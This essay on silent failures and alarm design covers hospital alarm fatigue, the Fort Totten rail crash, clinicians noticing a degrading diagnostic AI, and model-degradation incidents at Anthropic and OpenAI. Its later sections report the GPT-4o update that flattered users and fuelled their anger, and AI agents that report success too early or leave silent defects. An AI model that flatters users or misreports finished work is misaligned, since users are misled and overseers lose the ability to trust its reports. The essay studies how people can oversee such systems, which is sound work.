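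When a monitor alarm sounds, a nurse who is with another patient has to walk to the bed to check it. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

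Many false alarms had causes that a designer could fix. Some monitors missed heartbeats because the signal was weak in the leads the software used, although other leads on the same patient showed it clearly. Even true alarms could be useless. Of the 168 alarms that correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Newer figures from other hospitals suggest that the problem persists. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments in October and November 2023. The two larger departments each had one about every 30 seconds. About 86% of the alarms were technical, such as those caused by a loose sensor. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were false. Earlier studies cited by Klopfenstein, Flint and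 colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, found that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care call for any treatment.

The Swedish study also measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. Both times rose when more alarms were going off. Technical alarms alone ranged from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship is a straight line, 250 extra alarms an hour would add about two seconds to the median for the most severe alarms and about 50 seconds for the others.

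These staff seem to have kept up their response to the most important alarms and let the rest wait, as some of them said in interviews. That is closer to prioritizing than to general neglect. But confirming an alarm only means pressing a button, and a median doesn't show the slowest responses, where a patient is most likely to come to harm. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

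Hospitals should probably cut the number of alarms, if only for the patients' sleep. But Klopfenstein and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether removing useless alarms reduces alarm fatigue. Researchers only recently developed a validated questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue.

### Alarm floods

Hospital alarms go off all day, whereas a plant can be quiet for weeks and then have an alarm flood, in which a single fault pushes many readings out of range and sets off hundreds of alarms at once. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The computer that printed the alarms in order fell more than two hours behind. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the President's Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because "it wasn't giving us any useful information".

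All of those alarms could have been true. A flood of alarms is a different problem from false alarms, because raising each alarm's threshold would do little when many readings really are abnormal. The operator needs to know which alarms came first and which follow from the others.

In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The American industrial standard ISA-18.2 now treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that threshold.

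The limits are based more on surveys and industrial experience than on experiments, and an operator can handle more alarms if each needs only a glance. They are still useful for comparison. The two larger Swedish departments had 17 or 18 alarms an hour for each nurse on duty, or about three every ten minutes. Everyone nearby could hear the alarms, so each nurse heard many more than that.

A limit on alarms also tempts people to meet it by deleting alarms or hiding them from the operator. The Washington subway had hidden many alarms before its worst accident.

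### Fort Totten

On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

Metrorail detects trains by dividing the track into sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other, and a train's wheels divert the signal before it gets there. A missing signal therefore indicates a train. If a cable breaks, the signal also disappears, and the system holds other trains back from an empty section. Engineers call this fail-safe design, because a broken part leads to a delay instead of a crash.

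On 16 and 17 June, technicians replaced a part in circuit B2-304 and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At the higher power, the transmitter produced a stray signal that leaked through the metal equipment racks to the receiver. This signal resembled the real one closely enough for the circuit to register the track as empty. For the next five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it.

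An undetected train received no speed command, so its speed limit dropped to zero. The earlier trains presumably had enough momentum to roll into the next section, which detected them. On 22 June, one operator was driving by hand and entered B2-304 at about 25 mph, although he was allowed 45. His train stopped entirely inside it. The control system then commanded the train behind, which was running automatically, to accelerate to 55 mph. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but a curve had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to stop.

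The control centre had software that looked for this kind of failure. Each week it raised about 3,000 alarms for circuits that seemed to have lost a train and another 5,000 for circuits that reported a train on empty track, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms. Because there were so many, the transit authority classed them as minor, and the computer deleted any that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds.

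The NTSB concluded that this many alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. It inferred this from the number of alarms, since nobody had measured how controllers responded. It also concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to foresee the collision. This holds even for a perfectly alert controller, because it was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms, and their screens were not designed to warn of a collision.

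The alarms would have been more useful during the five days before the accident. The software deleted each alarm after a minute, so every failure looked new and trivial, even on a circuit that was failing under almost every train rather than flickering occasionally. A supervisor who explains away each anomaly separately misses the pattern in the same way. A daily count for each circuit would probably have made B2-304 stand out, at least against its own record before 17 June. Three weeks after the accident, the NTSB urged the authority to analyse the track data in real time and generate alerts for lost trains. The authority answered that it would first develop a better detection algorithm with fewer false alarms.

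### When the alarm itself fails

At Fort Totten the alarms probably worked, and nobody had a reason to act on them. An alarm can also stop working without anyone noticing. In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described four faults in the software that gives doctors alerts and reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* lists them:

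- A reminder to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug, stopped after the drug's internal identifier changed in another system.
- A reminder to screen children for lead stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule.
- A software upgrade set off numerous spurious alerts.
- A fault in an outside drug database led to alerts suggesting drugs such as aspirin for patients who were already taking one.

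The first two faults removed something from doctors' screens, while the last two were visible there, so doctors could complain about them. According to ThinkReliability, a consultancy that analysed the amiodarone case, the failure went unnoticed from 2009 until February 2013. If patients already on the drug kept the old identifier in their records, the reminder would have appeared less and less often over months, which is harder to notice than a sudden stop.

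The same researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had seen such malfunctions, and most had seen one within the past year, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. The true share could be lower, because officers who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, or higher, because the survey could include only malfunctions that someone had found.

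The causes tend to be mundane. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of the US Veterans Affairs health system, describes a clinician who chose to be notified only of abnormal test results. The computer had no cutoff for "abnormal" for one test, so the clinician was not notified of an abnormal result and missed it. In another case, a printer failed to print more than 1,000 letters telling patients their results.

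### Why absence is hard to notice

People find it harder to notice that something is missing than that something is there. In an experiment by Anne Treisman and Janet Souther (1985), people quickly found a circle with a line through it among plain circles, but were slow to find a plain circle among circles with lines. These participants at least knew what to look for, whereas a doctor who does not get a reminder has nothing on the screen to suggest that one is due.

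Missing alerts are also weak evidence. If a working alert goes off at random, λ times a day on average, the chance of hearing nothing for t days is

P(silence) = e^(−λt)

This falls to 1% only when the silence has lasted 4.6 times the average gap between alerts. Suppose that an alert goes off ten times a day across a hospital with 500 doctors:

| Who is listening | Average gap between alerts | Silence needed to suspect a fault |
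|---|---|---|
| The hospital's computer department | 2.4 hours | 11 hours |
| One doctor | 50 days | 230 days |
| The owner of an alarm for a once-in-ten-years fault | 10 years | 46 years |

The hospital could find out the same day by counting its alerts, while even a doctor with a perfect memory would need more than seven months. Waiting won't show whether an alarm that almost never goes off still works, so somebody has to test it.

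A heartbeat signal makes the test continuous. The alarm, or the device it watches, sends a short message at regular intervals to show that it is working, and a separate receiver raises an alarm if the messages stop. The receiver should tolerate an occasional lost message. If the device sends one message every second and 1% are lost at random, a receiver that reacts to three missing messages in a row will give a false alarm about every 12 days. One that waits for five will give a false alarm about once in 300 years and still detect a failed device within about five seconds.

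However, a heartbeat proves only that the part sending it is running. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver kept sending positions throughout the voyage, so a simple heartbeat would have shown nothing wrong. The track circuit at Fort Totten already worked this way. Trains could enter a section only while the receiver was getting its signal, but the stray signal had the same effect as the real one. A stronger check tests the whole chain. For example, a hospital could enter a fictitious patient on amiodarone every night and raise an alarm if no reminder appeared. That would have caught the changed identifier, provided the test patient's prescription used the new one.

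### Alarms in stages

A likelihood alarm has several levels, rather than just on and off, to show how probable a fault is. In the earlier example, the designer could issue a caution at the 1% threshold and a full alarm at the 0.01% threshold. In a million minutes, the supervisor would get about 180 full alarms, of which 45% would be right, and about 9,900 cautions, of which one in 600 would be right. Together, the two levels still catch 99 of the 100 faults, but a supervisor who ignores the cautions will miss the 17 faults that never trigger a full alarm.

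Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared likelihood alarms with ordinary ones in a 2014 laboratory experiment in which people also had a second task. With the likelihood alarm, people trusted the system more, complied with more of its alarms and did better at both tasks.

Automated cars can also give warnings in stages. An early monitoring request means only that the driver should look at the road because the car may need help. A take-over request, issued later, means that the driver should take control now. Many monitoring requests will turn out to be unnecessary, but a driver can respond to one by looking up, so a false alarm is little trouble.

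The case for an early request depends on how long drivers need to understand the traffic around them. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, showed 34 people traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. They got no better at judging how many cars were nearby once the clips reached somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. In a second experiment, people who had watched a dangerous scene for nine seconds chose the right manoeuvre only 75% of the time.

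Lu then tested monitoring requests on 41 drivers in a simulator. The car issued one 12 seconds before reaching a pedestrian crossing. If people were crossing, it issued a take-over request five seconds before it would hit them. Drivers looked at the road after the monitoring request, handled the take-over better than with a take-over request alone, and reported less workload and more trust. The two-stage system also warned drivers seven seconds earlier, so the study doesn't show that two stages are better than one early take-over request. But an early take-over request would have made drivers take control even when the crossing was empty.

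As in Volvo's track experiments, drivers who looked at the road did not always act. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave 32 BMW employees a monitoring request but no take-over request. In two of the six situations, a person or equipment moved into the lane two seconds later. Drivers who were only watching failed to intervene in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 2 of 20 for drivers who also had their hands on the wheel. Every driver in a separate group without automation changed lanes.

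The difference between watching and holding the wheel was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The researchers also grouped drivers by what they did rather than what they were told to do, so those who held the wheel may have been more cautious anyway. Volvo's researchers assigned people to hold the wheel or not and found no benefit from holding it. Gold and colleagues report that some drivers expected the car to deal with the danger itself, as did some drivers in Volvo's study.

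### Sound, touch and visible effort

*Determinants of take-over time*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' 2019 review of 129 experiments, found that drivers took over faster after a sound or a vibration than after a request that was only visual. Sound alone is not enough, because busy pilots can fail to hear an alarm. In 1999 Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter gave pilots in a simulator a device that vibrated against the wrist when the automation changed mode by itself. These pilots noticed more of the changes, and sooner, than pilots with only the usual display. Vibration is a promising remedy for missed mode changes, but pilots begin to confuse the vibrations if a cockpit uses more than a few different ones.

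All these warnings come after something has already crossed a threshold. A display can instead show continuously how hard the automation is working and how much margin it has left. The crew of China Airlines 006 could have got that information only from the angle of the control wheel. In 2007, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested such a display for adaptive cruise control, which maintains a car's distance from the vehicle ahead but can brake only gently. The display showed the gap and how fast it was closing. When the car had to brake harder than the system could, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently, and none of them crashed. Some switched the system off before it reached its limit.

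A continuous display also has drawbacks. Lu points out that it demands constant attention and that drivers easily neglect it while doing something else. It also depends on the same sensors as the automation. On the Turkish Airlines flight, a display explaining the autothrottle's actions could have shown the crew that it was using a height of −8 feet, which they would have recognised as absurd. But at Fort Totten, a display of the track ahead would have shown an empty section, as the controllers' screens did.

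## Do experts notice when an AI model gets worse?

Physicians who use a diagnostic AI can check it by examining the patient themselves, so experts like them should be a good safeguard against a model that gets worse without warning. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by asking 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation for each.

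The participants had read that the AI was right 96% of the time in validation, but the researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made them worse with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a serious problem.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They caught some of the AI's errors, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the AI. But they would have done better still to ignore it. Half of the participants gave an answer before seeing each recommendation, and from the second block on these unassisted answers were better than the assisted ones. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, so participants turned down some good advice.

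Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said so. No group worked with an AI that stayed the same, so the study can't show how many people would have reported a decline that had not happened.

### How much could they have noticed?

Nothing in the task told participants which answers were right. The only sign of trouble was that the AI disagreed with them more often. If a physician is right with probability a and the AI with probability r, and their errors are independent,

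chance of disagreement = a × (1 − r) + r × (1 − a)

For a physician who is right 80% of the time (an assumed figure), this gives:

| Block | AI's errors in ten cases | AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | n/a | 96% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 false alarm | 90% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | 60% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 0% | 8 |

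If the AI were as good as advertised, about one block of ten in 20 would still have five or more disagreements, so a physician who saw five in the third block and thought little of it was not unreasonable. Eight or more would occur in about one block in 5,500, so by the end anyone who kept count had strong evidence that the AI was worse than advertised.

How a physician should respond to a single disagreement is less obvious. When this physician, who is right 80% of the time, disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, the AI is right in six out of seven cases (0.96 × 0.2 against 0.04 × 0.8). A physician who believed the advertised accuracy and judged each case separately would keep deferring to the AI, even in the last block.

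Participants' ratings suggest that some blamed themselves. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, confidence in those first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI's.

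The evidence that confidence fell before trust is thin, and the researchers call it exploratory. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only on every fifth, and trust varied more from person to person, so a fall in trust would take longer to show up. Over the whole experiment, confidence after the recommendation fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust by 0.37. The small fall in trust is more striking than the order, because the AI went from 90% right to always wrong.

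### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means making a person form a judgement before they see the machine's answer. The researchers expected it to help. They randomly assigned 24 participants to listen to the recording, classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the recommendation. These participants could then revise their answer. The other 24 saw the recommendation before they heard the recording.

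Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, the cognitive-forcing group got 52% of answers right, compared with 65% in the other group, a difference of 1.25 answers per person. The pattern across the four blocks was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but a simple comparison of the two groups in the last block, based on the paper's averages and spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The experiment is decent evidence that cognitive forcing did not help here, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

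It also shows how bad advice did harm. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who changed an answer there to match the AI's gave up a correct one. Fatigue and the mismatched pictures can't explain this group's decline, because its first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout.

The sample limits how far the result applies to experts. Final-year students made up 37.5% of the participants, 46% reported no professional experience, and only about one in ten worked in cardiology. The study found no effect of experience, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate one. The blocks always came in the same order, and the decline was far steeper than most real ones would be. A slower decline would presumably be harder to notice, although a physician would also have more than 40 cases in which to notice it. The last block changed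 both the AI's accuracy and the pictures, so the researchers can't separate their effects.

### Steady advice that is sometimes wrong

Most trials with clinicians test whether they follow individual pieces of bad advice, not whether they notice a system getting worse over time. The best-known early example is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each person saw eight cases with chest X-rays and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the cases. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

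| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice both times | 28% | 17% |
| Got both of these cases wrong | 28% | 42% |

The paper takes this as a sign that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice and others consistently critical of it, but two cases per person are too few to show that. The figures imply that radiologists rejected wrong advice about half the time. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting it in each case, about a quarter would have rejected it twice and a quarter would have been fooled twice, which is close to what happened. The other physicians' results are also close to what would be expected if each had a 38% chance of rejecting wrong advice in each case. A hospital would need to test its physicians on many more cases to identify the critical ones.

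The radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. Their opinion of AI advice did not reliably predict whether they would follow it.

Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The supposed AI was right about the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong about 12 of the other 40. When it was wrong, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

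A more recent trial tested whether training in AI protects physicians from automation bias when they use ChatGPT. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial, which ran in Pakistan that summer. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT suggestions given to one group, and that group scored significantly lower than the group given error-free suggestions.

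So the course did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because every participant had taken it. Both the trial and the experiment by Gaube and colleagues compare bad advice with good advice, so neither shows whether physicians given bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. Schlicker's study allows that comparison because it includes unassisted answers.

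Seeing the AI's reasoning may not help much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, physicians diagnosed a case, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and then a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts were often no better than their first, or worse, and the reasoning did not remove the effect. The estimate of this effect is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to almost 5,900. It also counts an unchanged answer as part of the effect, even though a physician who ignores bad advice would leave the answer unchanged. Participants tended to rate the biased answers poorly, so they did not simply accept them.

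### When clinicians resist

Clinicians in one experiment coped well with an unreliable AI. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a more reliable and a less reliable version of a conversational AI. The doctors were 97.5% accurate with the better version and 95.5% accurate with the worse one, a difference of about nine errors in 440 diagnoses. With the worse version, their trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72 out of 5 and they took 14 seconds longer per case, perhaps because they were checking the AI's suggestions.

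The task was probably easy for them. They chose from only three diagnoses, and had up to 90 seconds with the patient's file before the AI's suggestion appeared. Physicians who find a task easy are more likely to be right when they disagree with the AI. If a physician is right 98% of the time and the AI 96%, the physician will be right about twice as often as the AI when they disagree. Schlicker's participants were less accurate, so they had more reason to doubt themselves. If this explanation is right, experts will notice a failing AI most easily on the cases where they need its help least.

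Cardiologists also say they would resist an AI that contradicted their diagnosis. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues surveyed 61 British consultants in 2026, and most said they would keep their own view and look for more evidence, such as another test or a second opinion. On average, they wanted to be 65% to 69% confident in their diagnosis before disregarding the AI, and those with more faith in AI tools wanted to be even more confident.

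The survey recorded intentions, and Gaube's radiologists show that attitudes and behaviour can differ. But it also describes cardiologists ordering another scan, an option they have in a clinic but that most experiments leave out. Schlicker's participants, for example, had to answer "normal" or "abnormal" on the spot.

The same paper analyses 854 patients whose heart scans went through an AI system called EchoGo Pro. The system rejected 26% of the scans because the images weren't good enough, while the clinicians found only about 1% inconclusive. These rejections are inconvenient, but staff can see them, unlike a silent failure. Where both the AI and the clinician gave a verdict, they disagreed in 113 of 625 cases, or 18%. Besides tracking the share of patients flagged as abnormal, a hospital could track this disagreement rate and investigate any jump.

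### Claude, August and September 2025

Outside an experiment, many people use the same model, so not all of them need to notice a decline. One in eight of Schlicker's participants mentioned the decline without prompting. If ten such physicians used the same AI and noticed independently of one another, the chance that at least one would mention a decline is 74%. Someone would then have to collect the reports and distinguish them from ordinary complaints.

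AI companies have had this problem on a large scale. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to one version, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for much longer conversations, and got worse answers.
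- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- Also from late August, a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, sometimes discarded the likeliest next word.

At first the routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the jump with that change.

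Anthropic's tests had missed these problems. The company says the tests were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which can mask a fault. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the compiler fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

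An average over all requests would have been nearly useless for finding the routing fault. Suppose that 10% of answers are normally bad, and 20% of those from the wrong servers. (Both figures are invented.) The sequential test described earlier, with a threshold of 100 to 1, would then need:

| Answers checked | Share that are bad | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 10.08% | about 1.3 million |
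| All requests, 16% misrouted | 11.6% | about 3,400 |
| Misrouted requests only | 20% | about 100 |

Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-ups tended to go there too, so some users got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. Both groups described their own experience accurately, but their reports contradicted each other and looked to Anthropic like random variation.

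Anthropic began investigating in late August and deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It rolled back the change that produced the stray characters eight days after making it. Thai text in an English answer is much easier to recognise and report as a fault than a slightly worse answer.

In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison called the episode notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

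### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, even though experts at the company had noticed a problem beforehand. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update passed its checks. The standard test results were good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, whose job was to spend time with the model and judge how it behaved, had said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test and trial results and released the update.

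The user trial was a poor check for flattery, because flattery tends to please people, and a more flattering model might have scored even better. The update had also introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the problem.

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly after the release. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a four-day fault could reach many of them.

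### Claude Code, spring 2026

Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 faults, but in March and April 2026 it again took complaints from users to uncover a decline. This time the trouble was in Claude Code, its programming tool, rather than in the model or the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

| Change | What users noticed | What the company's checks showed | Time until reversed or fixed |
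|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, to save time | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower scores, which Anthropic accepted | 34 days |
| 26 March: a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices | Nothing, in code reviews, automated tests or internal use | 15 days |
| 16 April: an instruction to keep answers short | Poorer code | Nothing in several weeks of testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop | 4 days |

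Anthropic announced the first change inside the program, so it was not silent, though many users disliked the trade-off. The bug is a better example of silent failure because Claude kept working while it had less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Anthropic's own staff had difficulty noticing the bug because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce in the versions they were using. Once the company started looking, it took more than a week to find the cause.

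Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints again made the problem look like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic credits the solution to users who sent reports through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples.

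Programmers have an advantage over the participants in Schlicker's experiment because code that fails to run is evidence that doesn't depend on their confidence. They can also compare their experiences with each other. But feedback is not always enough. The physicians who saw 60 patients' outcomes still kept believing useless AI labels.

### When users are wrong

Complaints can also mislead. In autumn 2025, a growing number of users said that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become worse. Neither the company's own use nor its main product statistics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports what a team of OpenAI engineers found after spending a week solely on investigating the problem.

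OpenAI found no large fault in Codex that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex summarised long conversations to save space, and doing this repeatedly made the results worse. More sessions were doing this over time. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests suggested that simpler set-ups worked better. Some users may therefore have noticed a real change in their results and wrongly blamed the model.

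Like the reports on Claude and GPT-4o, this is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders can't check most of it. Companies also publish such accounts only after users complain, so readers can't tell from the published cases how many declines nobody noticed.

The Codex team's most useful step was to change its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact conversation and hardware that produced it. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, and could look for clusters on particular machines instead of arguing about whether the model as a whole had got worse.

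## Can people catch the silent errors of AI agents?

The engineers who investigated Codex could compare complaints from many users, but someone who hands a task to an AI agent usually has to judge a single piece of work alone, when the agent reports that it has finished.

An agent also gives its supervisor much more to check than a diagnostic model does. The heart-sound model gave one answer per patient, whereas an agent may edit files, run commands and send messages over dozens of steps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any sign in the code the agent delivers.

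Watching every step an agent takes is rarely practical. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes a few developers who let an agent run for 15 to 25 minutes at a time, long enough for it to produce far more than they could read properly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

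Many users therefore rely on the agent's own report. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to postpone a briefing by a day. The agent should change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone. Agents often report success too early, and a user whose only evidence is the report cannot tell whether the agent made the right changes. The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty had the same weakness, because they used the position reported by the navigation system itself.

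### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers notice errors in an agent's code when the code looks finished and passes its checks. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom checked only the visible result. One said they did not go through much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

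In the main experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated themselves intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks. For each task, a coding agent wrote a function. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before they could submit it, but participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

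Participants worked through two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one task had correct code from the agent, one had code with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one had code with a visible defect that failed the checks, along with a comment pointing out the problem. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a known outcome. They had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 they failed to fix.

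| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
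| Conflicts | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |

Participants had some reason to be confident. If they repaired nearly all the visible defects and left the correct code alone, about four in five of the solutions they submitted were right. But their confidence was barely lower when they were wrong. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 for the silent defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they did not fix. Seeing their results did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate in the second round.

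More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so it could detect only large effects.

### The missing refund

In the billing task, the function had to work out what each member owed. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge has no effect. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give:

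| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

The first two tests give the same results with or without this defect, so they can't reveal it. The second checks a real requirement, but the code violates a different one. To think of the third, a programmer has to wonder what the code does with refunds. Reading the code carefully would also reveal the error.

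The defect in the conflicts task was an extra character, "<=" instead of "<", so the code treated a class starting at 10:00 as overlapping one that ended at 10:00. A typical example would not include one class starting exactly when another ended, and only one person in 12 fixed the defect.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks from their messages to the agent, test runs and edits.

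| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks, but in 23 of those 65 it was something like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant's apparent check was to copy the instructions to the agent and ask it to handle the edge cases, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong.

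In five tasks, participants had the wrong output on the screen but didn't understand what it meant. They were like the pilots who looked at the mode display without working out what the mode would do.

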